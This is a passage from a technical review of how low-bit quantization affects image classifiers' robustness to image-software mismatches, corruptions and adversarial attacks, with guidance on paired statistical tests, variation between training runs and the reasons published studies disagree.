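Compared with training on Pillow bilinear alone, mixing lowers the deviation from 2.02 to 0.27 and raises the worst accuracy by 3.7 points. If the device uses Pillow bilinear, however, mixing lowers accuracy by 0.42 points. Training on OpenCV bilinear images alone gives much of the benefit, lowering the deviation to 0.63. The test covers only methods used to train the mixed network, so it does not measure how well the network would handle a new one.

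Training with a mix of decoders gave a similar result. A network trained with Pillow's decoder scored 76.43 percent with Pillow and 75.31 percent with FFmpeg, while a network trained on all three decoders scored between 76.41 and 76.53 percent with each. The 1.1-point loss under FFmpeg is hard to reconcile with the other tables, where switching from Pillow to FFmpeg changes accuracy by a few hundredths of a point for most floating-point networks. The FFmpeg images in this experiment may have differed in some other way too.

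None of these networks were quantized. Random resizing would be easy to add to quantization-aware training, but a 2-bit network may have less spare capacity to handle the extra variety, so it could lose more accuracy.

Other defenses have done less well. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 reduced a ResNet-50's deviation to 0.42, but the model was only 53 percent accurate with Pillow bilinear resizing. *SysNoise* reports that adversarial training worsened the losses from decoding and resizing, and that no single method of altering the training images helped against every kind of mismatch.

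*SysNoise* also tested TENT, which adjusts a network to incoming images while it is in use. TENT increased ResNet-50's average loss due to resizing from 0.75 to 4.67 points. The paper's explanation is that the differences between images are so small that the adjustment does more harm than the noise.

When the developer knows which software the device will run, the simplest solution is to prepare the training and test images with that software. For a network that may run on many devices, mixed training is the better-tested choice.

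A benchmark needs to name the decoder, the resizing method, the library and its version, because the same resizing method can give different accuracy in different libraries. *BayesQ* (2025), a paper on post-training quantization, describes resizing its ImageNet images with the bicubic method to a shorter side of 256 pixels and cropping them to 224 by 224, without naming the library. For the ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues trained with Pillow bilinear, changing from Pillow's cubic method to OpenCV's lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, more than twice the largest gap between quantization methods in MQBench's 4-bit ResNet-50 comparison.

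## Turning the scores into a claim

In RobustMQ, ResNet18 quantized to 8 bits with DoReFa scored 71.51 percent on clean images, and its baseline scored 71.06. Those figures describe two networks tested on 50,000 photographs. Readers usually want to know whether the quantized network would also do better on new photographs, or whether 8-bit quantization helps ResNet18 in general. Answering the first question requires an estimate of sampling error, and answering the second also requires several training runs.

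### Sampling error

If a network classifies a share p of n randomly chosen images correctly, the standard error of that share is:

standard error = √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

On 50,000 images, the standard error is about 0.2 points at 70 percent accuracy and 0.05 points at 1.3 percent, the ResNet18 baseline's score under all of RobustMQ's attacks combined. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, which gives 70 ± 0.4 and 1.3 ± 0.1. Although the second interval is narrower in points, its margin of 0.1 is about 8 percent of the score, a larger share than in the first.

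ImageNet-C has 3.75 million images but only 50,000 different photographs, each corrupted in 75 ways, and a photograph that is hard to classify under snow is probably hard under fog too. Entering 3.75 million as n in the formula gives the baseline ResNet18's mean corruption accuracy a standard error of 0.02 points, which is too small. The tester should average the 75 results for each photograph and calculate the standard error from those 50,000 averages.

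### Comparing two networks on the same images

The two ResNet18 networks classified the same images, and many images are easy or hard for both. Only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference between their scores. If the networks had been tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.20² + 0.20²), or about 0.29 points, and the gap of 0.45 points would be only 1.6 standard errors, which is inconclusive.

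RobustMQ's tables do not include this breakdown, so the one below is invented to match the published totals:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **8-bit network right** | 32,640 | 3,115 |
| **8-bit network wrong** | 2,890 | 11,355 |

McNemar's test, the standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers, uses only the two cells where the networks disagree. With b and c as their counts:

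z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (3,115 − 2,890) / √6,005 = 2.9

A z-score beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to come from the choice of images. The paired standard error is 0.15 points, about half the unpaired one, which makes the same gap convincing.

The 12 percent disagreement in this example is realistic. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compared 66 ImageNet networks with an average accuracy of 75.6 percent. If two such networks made errors independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 63 percent of images. According to *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), the observed agreement is about 25 points higher, so only one network is right on about 12 percent of images. A quantized network may disagree even less with the baseline it started from.

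Paired tests cannot make up for a small test set. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) ran paired tests on about 600 test images to compare networks that detect pneumonia in children, and could not distinguish most of the pretrained ones from each other.

Testing many differences also produces false alarms. RobustMQ's corruption table for ResNet18 covers 11 quantized networks and 15 corruptions, which allows 165 comparisons with the baseline. If quantization had no effect, about eight of them would still be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A tester should choose the main comparisons in advance or set a stricter threshold for the rest.

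### Variation between training runs

Estimates of sampling error and paired tests both treat the two networks as fixed, so they don't account for variation between training runs. Repeating the same recipe with a different random seed would produce a different network.

Variation between training runs matters little on clean images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet with one recipe. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, so the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, close to what a paired test already allows for. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be 0.034 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. Most of the observed variation came from borderline images that each run happened to get right or wrong.

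For the same reason, a tester should not publish the best of several runs. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

Networks that are nearly equal on clean images can differ much more on unusual ones. In Jordan's experiment, the estimated standard deviation rose to 0.18 points on photographs of objects in odd positions and settings, and to 0.26 on sketches. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) measured the variation on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. It compared 50 ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch with 30 copies of a larger pretrained network, BiT, each fine-tuned separately on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy, then the standard deviation between runs in points:

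| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 / 0.1 | 86.2 / 0.1 |
| Brightness | 60.7 / 0.3 | 72.3 / 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 / 0.7 | 51.5 / 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 / 0.8 | 46.2 / 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 / 2.4 | 55.5 / 0.8 |

Sampling error at 19.7 percent is about 0.2 points, so nearly all the variation under pixelation comes from real differences between the networks. Clean accuracy was a poor predictor of which runs would do well. The BiT results are relevant to quantization-aware training because they show that networks fine-tuned from the same starting point can still differ.

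Accuracy averaged over all 15 corruptions can still vary substantially between seeds. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, trained eight ResNet-18 networks with different seeds using their method for improving corruption robustness. Accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2 to 37.6 percent, while clean accuracy stayed between 68.2 and 68.5 percent. In one comparison, the method raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 32.9 to 34.8 percent, a gain smaller than the range between seeds. The method makes random changes to the network's filters during training, so results from ordinary fine-tuning may vary less.

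The 8-bit ResNet18 networks in RobustMQ lose about 1.1 points on corrupted images, and Xiao and colleagues report one figure for each setting. If quantization-aware training varies as much from run to run as Yang and colleagues' method, a single run cannot establish a loss of that size for any one network. All 36 quantized networks fell below their baselines, which is stronger evidence, although they share only four baselines.

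Comparable measurements for accuracy under attack are harder to find. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied certified robustness, which counts an image only if a proof shows that no small change to it can cause a misclassification. Over ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8 points and the gap between the best and worst seeds was 83 points. These numbers do not transfer to RobustMQ because accuracy under attack is a different measure, but they are a reason not to assume that adversarial scores are as stable as clean ones.

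If the standard deviation between runs is s and the tester trains k networks of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is s√(2/k). For ResNet-50 under reduced contrast, s is 0.8 points, so five runs of each kind give a standard error of 0.5 points. Under pixelation, s is 2.4 points and the same number of runs gives a standard error of 1.5 points.

Giving the quantized network and its matched control the same seed may not help much. On CIFAR-10, Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 early in training and compared the result with an unmodified run. The two networks disagreed on 5.14 percent of predictions, while networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19 percent. Rounding changes far more than one weight. Changes made later in training had a smaller effect, so fine-tuning a trained network may be less sensitive to such changes.

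### Two claims checked against the table

Xiao and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness generally decreases as the bit-width increases. Their worst-case accuracies, which count an image only if the network withstands every attack, allow 36 comparisons between neighboring bit-widths:

| Change in bit-width | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | 11 | 0 |
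| 6 to 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 8 to 32 (the baseline) | 11 | 0 |

The general claim holds in 33 of the 36. The three exceptions are the steps from 6 to 8 bits in the three architectures that converged with DoReFa: ResNet18 rises from 1.11 to 1.49 percent, RegNetX600M from 0.98 to 1.34, and ResNet50 from 5.83 to 6.12.

A paired test can show whether the choice of images explains these rises, even without the image-by-image results. The 6-bit ResNet18 was right on about 555 images and the 8-bit one on about 745, so they disagree on at most 1,300. z is therefore at least 190/√1,300, or 5.3. The same calculation gives a minimum of 5.3 for RegNetX600M and 1.9 for ResNet50. The two ResNet50 networks were each right on roughly 3,000 images, and their z would exceed 2 if about 350 of those images were the same, which is likely.

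The rises are therefore real for these networks under these attacks. New training runs may not reproduce them, because even if rises and falls were equally likely, three architectures would all change in the same direction one time in four.

The 6-bit DoReFa ResNet18 is also the only one of the 36 quantized networks that scores below its baseline in the worst case. The table supports a narrower claim than the published one: "In all 11 pairs of architecture and method, the 4-bit network had higher worst-case accuracy than the 6-bit and 8-bit ones at the small attack budget, with one training run reported for each." This claim does not attribute the difference between quantized and floating-point networks to rounding, because that would require a matched control.

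The claim about architectures fares worse. Xiao and colleagues give the order of adversarial robustness as MobileNetV2, then RegNetX600M, then ResNet. Seven settings have results for all four networks:

| Setting | MobileNetV2 (%) | RegNetX600M (%) | ResNet18 (%) | ResNet50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACT, 4-bit | 6.73 | 6.21 | 4.03 | 13.71 |
| PACT, 6-bit | 1.03 | 1.91 | 1.94 | 7.78 |
| PACT, 8-bit | 0.79 | 1.37 | 1.50 | 6.21 |
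| LSQ, 4-bit | 5.39 | 2.05 | 1.78 | 7.22 |
| LSQ, 6-bit | 2.31 | 1.29 | 1.49 | 4.38 |
| LSQ, 8-bit | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.36 | 3.48 |
| Baseline | 0.32 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 3.01 |

If ResNet50 represents the ResNet family, the order fails in all seven settings because ResNet50 always comes first. If ResNet18 represents the family, the order holds only at 4 bits. It is exactly reversed for the baselines and for PACT at 6 and 8 bits, though some of the gaps are too small to interpret. At 8 bits, MobileNetV2 is clearly last among the three smaller networks, but ResNet18 leads RegNetX600M by about 65 images, which could be due to chance.

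The table shows that ResNet50 had the highest worst-case accuracy in every setting. The scores are not enough to rank the families, because ResNet50 is also by far the largest of the four networks and the order of the other three depends on the method and bit-width.

### Why one combined score misleads

A single robustness score would be convenient, but quantization can have opposite effects on different kinds of noise. The three results below are for ResNet18, at full precision and quantized to 2 bits with DoReFa:

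| Test | Baseline (%) | 2-bit (%) | 2-bit divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, worst case | 1.30 | 5.55 | 4.27 |
| Corruptions, average | 32.78 | 23.30 | 0.71 |
| Decoding and resizing, average | 70.31 | 59.51 | 0.85 |

The average of the three accuracies is 34.8 percent for the baseline and 29.5 percent for the 2-bit network, so the quantized network looks worse. The average of the three ratios is 1.94, so the quantized network looks almost twice as robust as the baseline. Both calculations are reasonable and use the same results, but averaging the ratios gives very large weight to a gain of 4 percentage points on a test where both networks are nearly always wrong.

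The right weights depend on the use, so no formula removes this problem. For a wildlife camera, weather and blur matter far more than adversarial attacks. Reporting the scores separately lets readers apply weights that suit their own use.

### CrowdCC's control and normalization

The crowd-counting benchmark *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) is a useful example to follow. It tested 26 networks that estimate the number of people in a photograph, using four datasets and 23 corruptions, including rain, defocus and video compression, at three severities. Hasan and Peng compiled each network with TensorRT, NVIDIA's deployment software, in three versions: 32-bit floating point (FP32), 16-bit floating point (FP16), and 8-bit integer (INT8), with the INT8 version quantized after training.

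The FP16 version serves as a control. It goes through the same compiler as the INT8 version but loses very little precision, so it shows how much the scores move when almost nothing important has changed. Each version's loss under corruption is relative to its own error on clean images:

relative degradation = 100 × (average error on corrupted images − clean error) / clean error

The error is the average difference between the estimated and true counts. Across 104 pairs of network and dataset, relative degradation differed from the FP32 value by a median of 0.04 points for FP16 and 1.91 for INT8. The INT8 difference was larger in 102 of the pairs. This is good evidence that 8-bit quantization changed how the networks responded to corruption.

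INT8 had no consistent direction of effect, lowering relative degradation in 60 pairs and raising it in 44. A sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, gives p = 0.141. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 14 percent of the time. Each network appears in four pairs, so Hasan and Peng repeated the test with one result per network and found a split of 16 to 10 (p = 0.327). A benchmark that averaged the signed changes could have missed the effect, since rises and falls would partly cancel.

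Normalizing by clean error has its own risks. ZIP-Nano, one of the smaller networks, had lower error at INT8 than at FP32 on both clean and corrupted images from one dataset:

| ZIP-Nano on ShanghaiTech A | Clean error | Corrupted error | Relative degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 70.5 | 86.1 | 22 |
| INT8 | 62.3 | 82.9 | 33 |

Relative degradation rose by half even though the INT8 version counted people more accurately on both clean and corrupted images. Very small clean errors also inflate the measure, and the largest shifts occurred on the dataset with the fewest people per image. Hasan and Peng therefore report clean error, corrupted error and relative degradation together.

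An ImageNet test can use the FP16 control. The tester compiles the baseline at FP32, FP16 and INT8 with the same software, runs all three versions on the same images, and treats the shifts between FP32 and FP16 as the background level. This control does not replace repeated training, because all three versions come from one trained network. Quantization-aware training also needs a control with matched fine-tuning, because FP16 conversion involves none.

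The normalization needs more care because it can change which network looks more robust. Dividing by clean error, as CrowdCC does, gives RobustMQ's ResNet18 baseline a relative degradation of 132 percent and the 2-bit DoReFa version 104 percent, so the 2-bit network looks more robust. Under RobustMQ's relative accuracy drop, which divides by clean accuracy, the baseline looks more robust.

CrowdCC also has limits. Its corruptions are synthetic, and many of the INT8 versions still ran some operations at higher precision. Hasan and Peng measured speed and energy on the small device but accuracy only on a data-center processor.

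### A reporting checklist

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Quantization method, bits for weights and for activations, and layers left at higher precision | Treating every "8-bit" network as equivalent |
| Number of networks that failed to converge | Judging a bit-width only by its successes |
| Results for the original baseline and a matched control | Crediting rounding with the effect of extra training |
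| Image library, version, decoder and resizing method, for training and testing | Mistaking a software mismatch for an effect of quantization |
| Attack settings, budgets, the gradient used for rounding, and results for each attack | Mistaking a weak or broken attack for a robust network |
| Clean accuracy and accuracy under noise, next to any ratio | Rewarding a network for having little accuracy to lose |
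| A separate score for each kind of noise | Letting a gain on one noise hide a loss on another |
| Confidence intervals and paired tests, with image-by-image results available | Mistaking the luck of the test images for a difference between networks |
| Number of training runs, with the average and standard deviation | Mistaking one lucky run for a better method |
| Number of comparisons that agree and disagree with each general claim | Turning a few good examples into a rule |
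| Whether the scores come from simulation or integer hardware | Promising accuracy that the device may not deliver |

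## Why published studies disagree

Researchers disagree about whether quantization makes networks more robust to attacks. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) concluded that rounding weights and activations to −1 or 1 can slightly improve resistance to some attacks. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) found that ordinary quantization makes networks easier to fool. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) concluded that quantization gives little real protection and can cause severe gradient masking. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (Gorsline, Smith and Merkel, 2021) found that it can help or hurt depending on the strength of the attack.

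Two later papers tried to explain the conflict. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed the earlier experiments, and *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* compared many ways of quantizing a single network. Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, tested vision-language models, which classify an image by finding the text description that fits it best, but did not attack them. They report that lower precision can improve reliability.

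The table sets these studies beside RobustMQ. Its last column names the principles of a fair test that each study did not meet.

| Study | Images | Networks | Quantization | Attack or noise | Finding | Principles not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | ImageNet | Four convolutional networks | DoReFa, PACT, LSQ; 2–8 bits | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack from 0.5/255; corruptions; image software | More robust to attack, less to other noise | Matched control, uncertainty |
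| Galloway and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network, Wide ResNet | 1-bit weights and activations, random rounding | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, a black-box attack | Slightly more robust to some attacks | Realistic images, attacks suited to random rounding |
| Lin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, Wide ResNet | Activations at 1–5 bits | FGSM at 8/255 | Less robust | Realistic images, strong attacks, uncertainty |
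| Bernhard and colleagues | CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) | Small convolutional network | BinaryConnect, BinaryNet, DoReFa; 1–4 bits | FGSM, BIM and SPSA at about 8/255; Carlini-Wagner and ZOO | Little real protection | Realistic images, uncertainty |
| Gorsline and colleagues | MNIST, points on two spirals | One hidden layer of 100 units | Weights at 1–10 bits | FGSM from 0 to 0.5 (pixels run from 0 to 1) | Depends on attack strength | Realistic images, strong attacks |
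| *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* | CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | PWLQ after training, PACT during it; 2–8 bits | PGD and AutoAttack, up to 8/255 | Depends on starting weights and training | Realistic images, uncertainty |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Six studies, from MNIST to ImageNet | Various | Various | Mostly FGSM and PGD | Mixed without adversarial training, better with it | No check that the attacks worked |
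| Bouguerra and colleagues | ImageNet variants, CIFAR-10-C | Ten vision-language models | 16 methods; 4–8-bit weights, 8-bit activations | Four corruptions at severity 3 | Better under corruption, slightly worse on most ImageNet variants | Adversarial attacks, corruptions of realistic images |

### How rounding can enlarge a disturbance

Lin and colleagues found that rounding the activations inside their networks made the networks more vulnerable to attacks, even though rounding the colors of an image to fewer levels was already a known defense. They attribute this to error amplification.

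On a grid with a step of 0.1, an activation of 0.52 rounds to 0.5. If an attack moves the activation to 0.54, it still rounds to 0.5, so rounding removes the disturbance. If the attack moves it to 0.56, it rounds to 0.6, so rounding increases the disturbance from 0.04 to 0.1.

Later layers can compound the damage. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the most by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, and the constant for a whole network is at most the product of the constants for its layers:

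Lip(network) ≤ Lip(layer 1) × Lip(layer 2) × … × Lip(layer L)

If each of 28 layers can enlarge a disturbance by 10 percent, the network can enlarge it about 14-fold. A disturbance of 0.01, which the grid above would usually remove, could then grow to 0.14, more than one grid step.

To test the idea, Lin and colleagues took 128 CIFAR-10 images and measured how far an attack moved the activations after the first layer of a Wide ResNet:

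distance = ‖A − A_adv‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

Rounding activations to 3 bits reduced the distance between the clean and attacked images' activations at small attack budgets, but increased it at budgets above 3 brightness steps. In a VGG-16, this distance also grew from layer to layer, and it grew more in networks with fewer bits.

The result must depend on where the activations lie on the grid. Suppose they are spread evenly over a grid with a step of 0.1, and each one moves by 0.02. One in five crosses a rounding boundary, so its rounded value changes by 0.1, while the others do not change. The average change is still 0.02, but the root-mean-square change, which corresponds to ℓ2 distance, rises from 0.02 to 0.045. With evenly spread activations, rounding would therefore enlarge even small disturbances. In the experiment it shrank them, probably because many activations were close to zero. Lin and colleagues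 used a range from 0 to 6. On a 3-bit grid over that range, an activation that stays below 0.43 during the attack still rounds to zero, which removes the disturbance.

The next table gives the percent accuracy of the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The last two rows are for Defensive Quantization, which adds a penalty during training to keep each layer's Lipschitz constant near 1.

| Wide ResNet | 32-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
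|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean images | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 42.0 |
| Ordinary, FGSM at 8/255 | 39.3 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| With penalty, clean images | 95.9 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| With penalty, FGSM at 8/255 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 |

Without the penalty, the network rounded to 5 bits is as accurate as the 32-bit original on clean images but 9 points less accurate under FGSM. VGG-16 lost about 25 points in the same comparison. With the penalty, the rounded network is more accurate than the original under FGSM, but most of the gain comes from the penalty rather than the rounding. Training the 32-bit network with the same penalty raised its accuracy by 9.8 points, and rounding added at most another 2.7.

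FGSM is too weak to support a general claim that quantized networks are less robust. When Lin and colleagues attacked the ordinary 32-bit network with PGD at the same budget, its accuracy fell to 1 percent, so nearly all of its 39.3 percent accuracy under FGSM came from the weakness of the attack. They give no PGD scores for ordinary quantized networks, and at this budget those scores could not be much lower than 1 percent. Quantization may have made the networks easier to fool with a single-step attack without changing how many images a stronger attack could fool.

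Lin and colleagues checked for gradient masking by computing attacks on a separate VGG-16 and transferring them to the quantized networks. Ordinary quantization again lowered accuracy. This supports their finding for weak attacks, though at 1 and 2 bits some of the loss must come from lower clean accuracy.

### Opposite results from nearly the same test

Bernhard and colleagues used FGSM on CIFAR-10 with almost the same perturbation budget, also on networks trained with rounding and without attacked images. Under attack, their floating-point network had 12 percent accuracy, while versions with 2 to 4 bits for both weights and activations had 17 to 19 percent. Rounding to 4 bits therefore lowered accuracy under attack by 20 points in Lin and colleagues' network and raised it by 6 points in Bernhard and colleagues' network. The test set has 10,000 images, so sampling chance cannot explain either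 difference.

This conflict probably reflects a real difference between the networks, because the attack, budget and dataset do not explain it. Lin and colleagues used a much larger architecture and clipped activations at 6, whereas DoReFa clips them at 1. The wider range makes the steps six times as large, but a network can rescale its activations to compensate. Nobody has swapped the quantizers between the two architectures, which would show whether the quantizer or the architecture matters.

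The conflict also matters less than it seems, because stronger attacks bring nearly all of these networks close to zero. Here are Bernhard and colleagues' CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, for networks with rounded weights and activations:

| Attack | 32-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 88 | 87 | 79 |
| FGSM | 12 | 18 | 19 | 66 |
| BIM (repeated FGSM) | 7 | 6 | 6 | 66 |
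| Carlini-Wagner | 3 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| SPSA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| ZOO | 0 | 73 | 83 | 56 |

Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the network and uses the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding. SPSA and ZOO are gradient-free attacks based on finite differences. All the attacks except FGSM ran on 1,000 images, so differences of one or two points at 2 and 4 bits could be due to chance.

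### Binarized networks

The 1-bit column explains most of the conflict between Galloway et al. and Bernhard et al. Someone who tested only with FGSM and BIM would conclude that the binarized network is extremely robust. Repeating FGSM, as BIM does, made no difference. However, BIM is a weak iterative attack here because its steps add up to exactly the budget, so a pixel reaches the edge of its allowed range only if every step moves it in the same direction.

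Carlini-Wagner lowered accuracy from 66 to 11 percent, but it has no fixed ℓ∞ limit and changed some pixels by more than FGSM could. SPSA is a fairer comparison because it had the same ℓ∞ budget as FGSM. It still lowered accuracy to 16 percent, so at least 50 of the 66 points were false robustness. The remaining 16 points may be real robustness or reflect a loss surface that is hard to search. Gupta and Ajanthan's later attacks reduced the accuracy of similar networks almost to zero, which favors the second explanation.

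Random rounding caused another problem for Galloway and colleagues. A network that rounds randomly can change each time it runs, so the attacker computes a gradient for one version and then attacks another. Averaging the gradient over many runs can correct for this. Lin and colleagues also object that random rounding is impractical because the hardware would need a random number generator. Studies of binarized networks therefore disagree mostly because their test protocols differ, and a binarized network's score under a basic gradient attack is poor evidence of robustness.

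ZOO shows that gradient-free attacks can fail on quantized networks too. It estimates the slope for each pixel from two nearby values of its objective g:

slope ≈ [g(x + h) − g(x − h)] / 2h

Suppose h moves an activation by 0.0001 in each direction on a grid with a step of 0.1. At 0.52, both shifted values round to 0.5, so the estimated slope of the rounding is zero. At 0.55, one rounds to 0.5 and the other to 0.6, so the estimate is 0.1/0.0002, or 500. The attack therefore gets either no direction or a greatly exaggerated slope. ZOO left the 2-bit network with 83 percent accuracy, although SPSA reduced the same network's accuracy to zero.

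When Bernhard and colleagues rounded only the weights, the ZOO attack worked perfectly and the networks were not clearly more robust to any of the attacks tested. Gupta and Ajanthan, by contrast, found heavy gradient masking in networks with 1-bit weights and traced it to extreme logits. Bernhard and colleagues found that rounding the weights barely changed the variance of their networks' logits. The two results are consistent if the masking comes from the size of the logits, which depends on the network and how it scales them.

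Findings on transferred attacks also appear to conflict. Bernhard and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between networks of different bit-widths, whose gradients were almost perpendicular, whereas Rehman and Shafique found nearly identical gradients before and after 8-bit quantization. Bit-width may explain some of the difference, but Bernhard and colleagues also appear to have trained each network separately, which can produce quite different gradients even in two floating-point networks. Testing transfer between two such floating-point networks would have shown how much of the poor transfer came from rounding.

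### Weight rounding and attack strength

Gorsline and colleagues offer a geometric reason why rounding weights might help. With fewer possible weight values, a network can divide the space of inputs into fewer, larger regions, so the average input lies farther from a boundary. For weights of q bits and images of n pixels, they derive:

average distance to a boundary ≈ 1 / (2^(q + 1/2) × n^(3/2))

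Each extra bit halves the distance between quantization levels, so a smaller perturbation can push a value from one level to the next. But using fewer bits makes similar classes harder to separate, which lowers accuracy even without an attack. The two effects should balance at some attack strength, which some researchers call the critical attack strength.

The experiments averaged five training runs per setting. On MNIST, networks with more weight bits were more accurate up to an FGSM budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness steps. Above that, networks with fewer bits were more accurate, and 1-bit weights did best. On the spirals, the crossover came at 0.125. The two crossover budgets are closer in ℓ2 distance, at 0.28 for MNIST and 0.18 for the spirals, because an MNIST image has 784 values and a point on a spiral has two.

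The formula, which Gorsline and colleagues present as a pessimistic bound, correctly predicts the direction of the effect on MNIST but not its size. For 1-bit weights and 784 pixels, it gives an average distance of about 0.00002, far too small to be consistent with the accuracies they observed. It also predicts that the distance keeps halving with every added bit, but their results hardly changed beyond 10 bits.

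Gorsline and colleagues' result does not directly conflict with Lin and colleagues' account, though it seems to reverse it. In Lin and colleagues' account, rounding helps against small disturbances and hurts against large ones. They rounded activations and measured how far the attack moved them. Gorsline and colleagues rounded weights and measured accuracy, so at very small attack budgets their ranking mostly repeats the ranking on clean images. A network can lose clean accuracy from coarse weights and still remove small disturbances by rounding its activations.

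A real disagreement may remain over large budgets, where one team found that fewer bits help and the other found that they hurt. Neither result is reliable, because both teams used FGSM. On the spirals, accuracy under attack fell to zero and then rose again as the budget grew. FGSM uses its whole budget, so it pushed some points through a region of the other class and back into one of their own. A good attack would have stopped in the other class's region, so accuracy could not have risen with the budget. Gorsline and colleagues also say that gradient masking may explain one activation function's strong results.

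### Training and starting weights

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* attributes the conflicting findings to differences in the quantization pipeline. Its experiments varied the starting weights (random, ordinarily trained or adversarially trained), whether quantization came after or during training, whether the training used clean or attacked images, and the bit-width. One set of tests also varied the amount of training data.

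Each pair below gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, then under PGD at 8/255, in percent:

| Starting weights and further training | 32-bit | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no further training | 92.15 / 0.00 | 91.98 / 0.00 | 91.84 / 0.00 | 87.91 / 0.02 |
| Adversarial, no further training | 77.06 / 46.43 | 76.95 / 46.58 | 76.95 / 47.74 | 76.16 / 47.84 |
| Adversarial, then clean images | 90.93 / 0.00 | 90.48 / 0.03 | 90.28 / 0.13 | 88.95 / 0.10 |
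| Adversarial, then attacked images | 77.46 / 46.34 | 77.41 / 47.36 | 77.62 / 47.57 | 76.18 / 48.48 |
| Ordinary, then attacked images | 70.65 / 41.25 | 67.23 / 36.89 | 67.51 / 37.14 | 64.95 / 50.29 |
| Random, then attacked images | 76.30 / 46.83 | 74.41 / 46.79 | 74.04 / 46.48 | 72.17 / 45.83 |

The 32-bit column provides a matched control for each quantized network. In the third row, fine-tuning an adversarially trained network on clean images reduced its robustness from 46.43 percent to zero without any quantization. Someone who tested only the 4-bit version might have blamed quantization for the loss, although changing the bit-width usually changed robustness by 2 percentage points or less.

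The small changes within rows do not support firm rules. For an adversarially trained network quantized without further training, the paper's text says robustness falls as the bit-width decreases, but the robustness it reports rises from 46.43 percent at 32 bits to 47.84 percent at 4 bits. The choice of 10,000 test images could produce a difference close to these 1.4 points, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. The one large change, from 37.14 to 50.29 percent in the fifth row, comes with a loss of clean accuracy. It was also measured only with PGD, so gradient masking might explain it.

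Differences in the pipeline can explain conflicts between studies that used adversarial training and studies that did not. Lin and colleagues tested an earlier defense that rounds activations after a hyperbolic tangent. When they used it to train a 2-bit ResNet-18 on attacked images, the network scored 71.03 percent under direct PGD, compared with 50.51 percent for the floating-point version. This apparent gain of 20 points came with clear signs of gradient masking, since attacks transferred from another network reduced accuracy further, to 61.57 percent. With a simpler activation function, the 2-bit network showed no such signs and scored 48.90 percent under direct PGD, slightly below the floating-point version.

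The pipeline does not explain why Lin et al. and Bernhard et al. got opposite FGSM results, because neither team used adversarial training in that comparison.

### RobustMQ and the earlier attack results

Some of the reported conflict comes from inaccurate citations. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* lists RobustMQ, by Xiao and colleagues, among the studies in which fewer bits reduce adversarial robustness, but Xiao and colleagues report the opposite. It lists Lin and colleagues among those in which fewer bits increase robustness, which is true only of networks trained with their penalty. The paper later correctly describes what Lin and colleagues found about ordinary quantization.

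RobustMQ's results still conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, but the protocols differ enough to explain the conflict. RobustMQ's small ℓ∞ budget is a sixteenth of the one Lin and colleagues used, and at the larger budget its networks all score almost zero. Error amplification is also consistent with a gain in robustness at small budgets, where rounding removes more of the disturbance than it adds.

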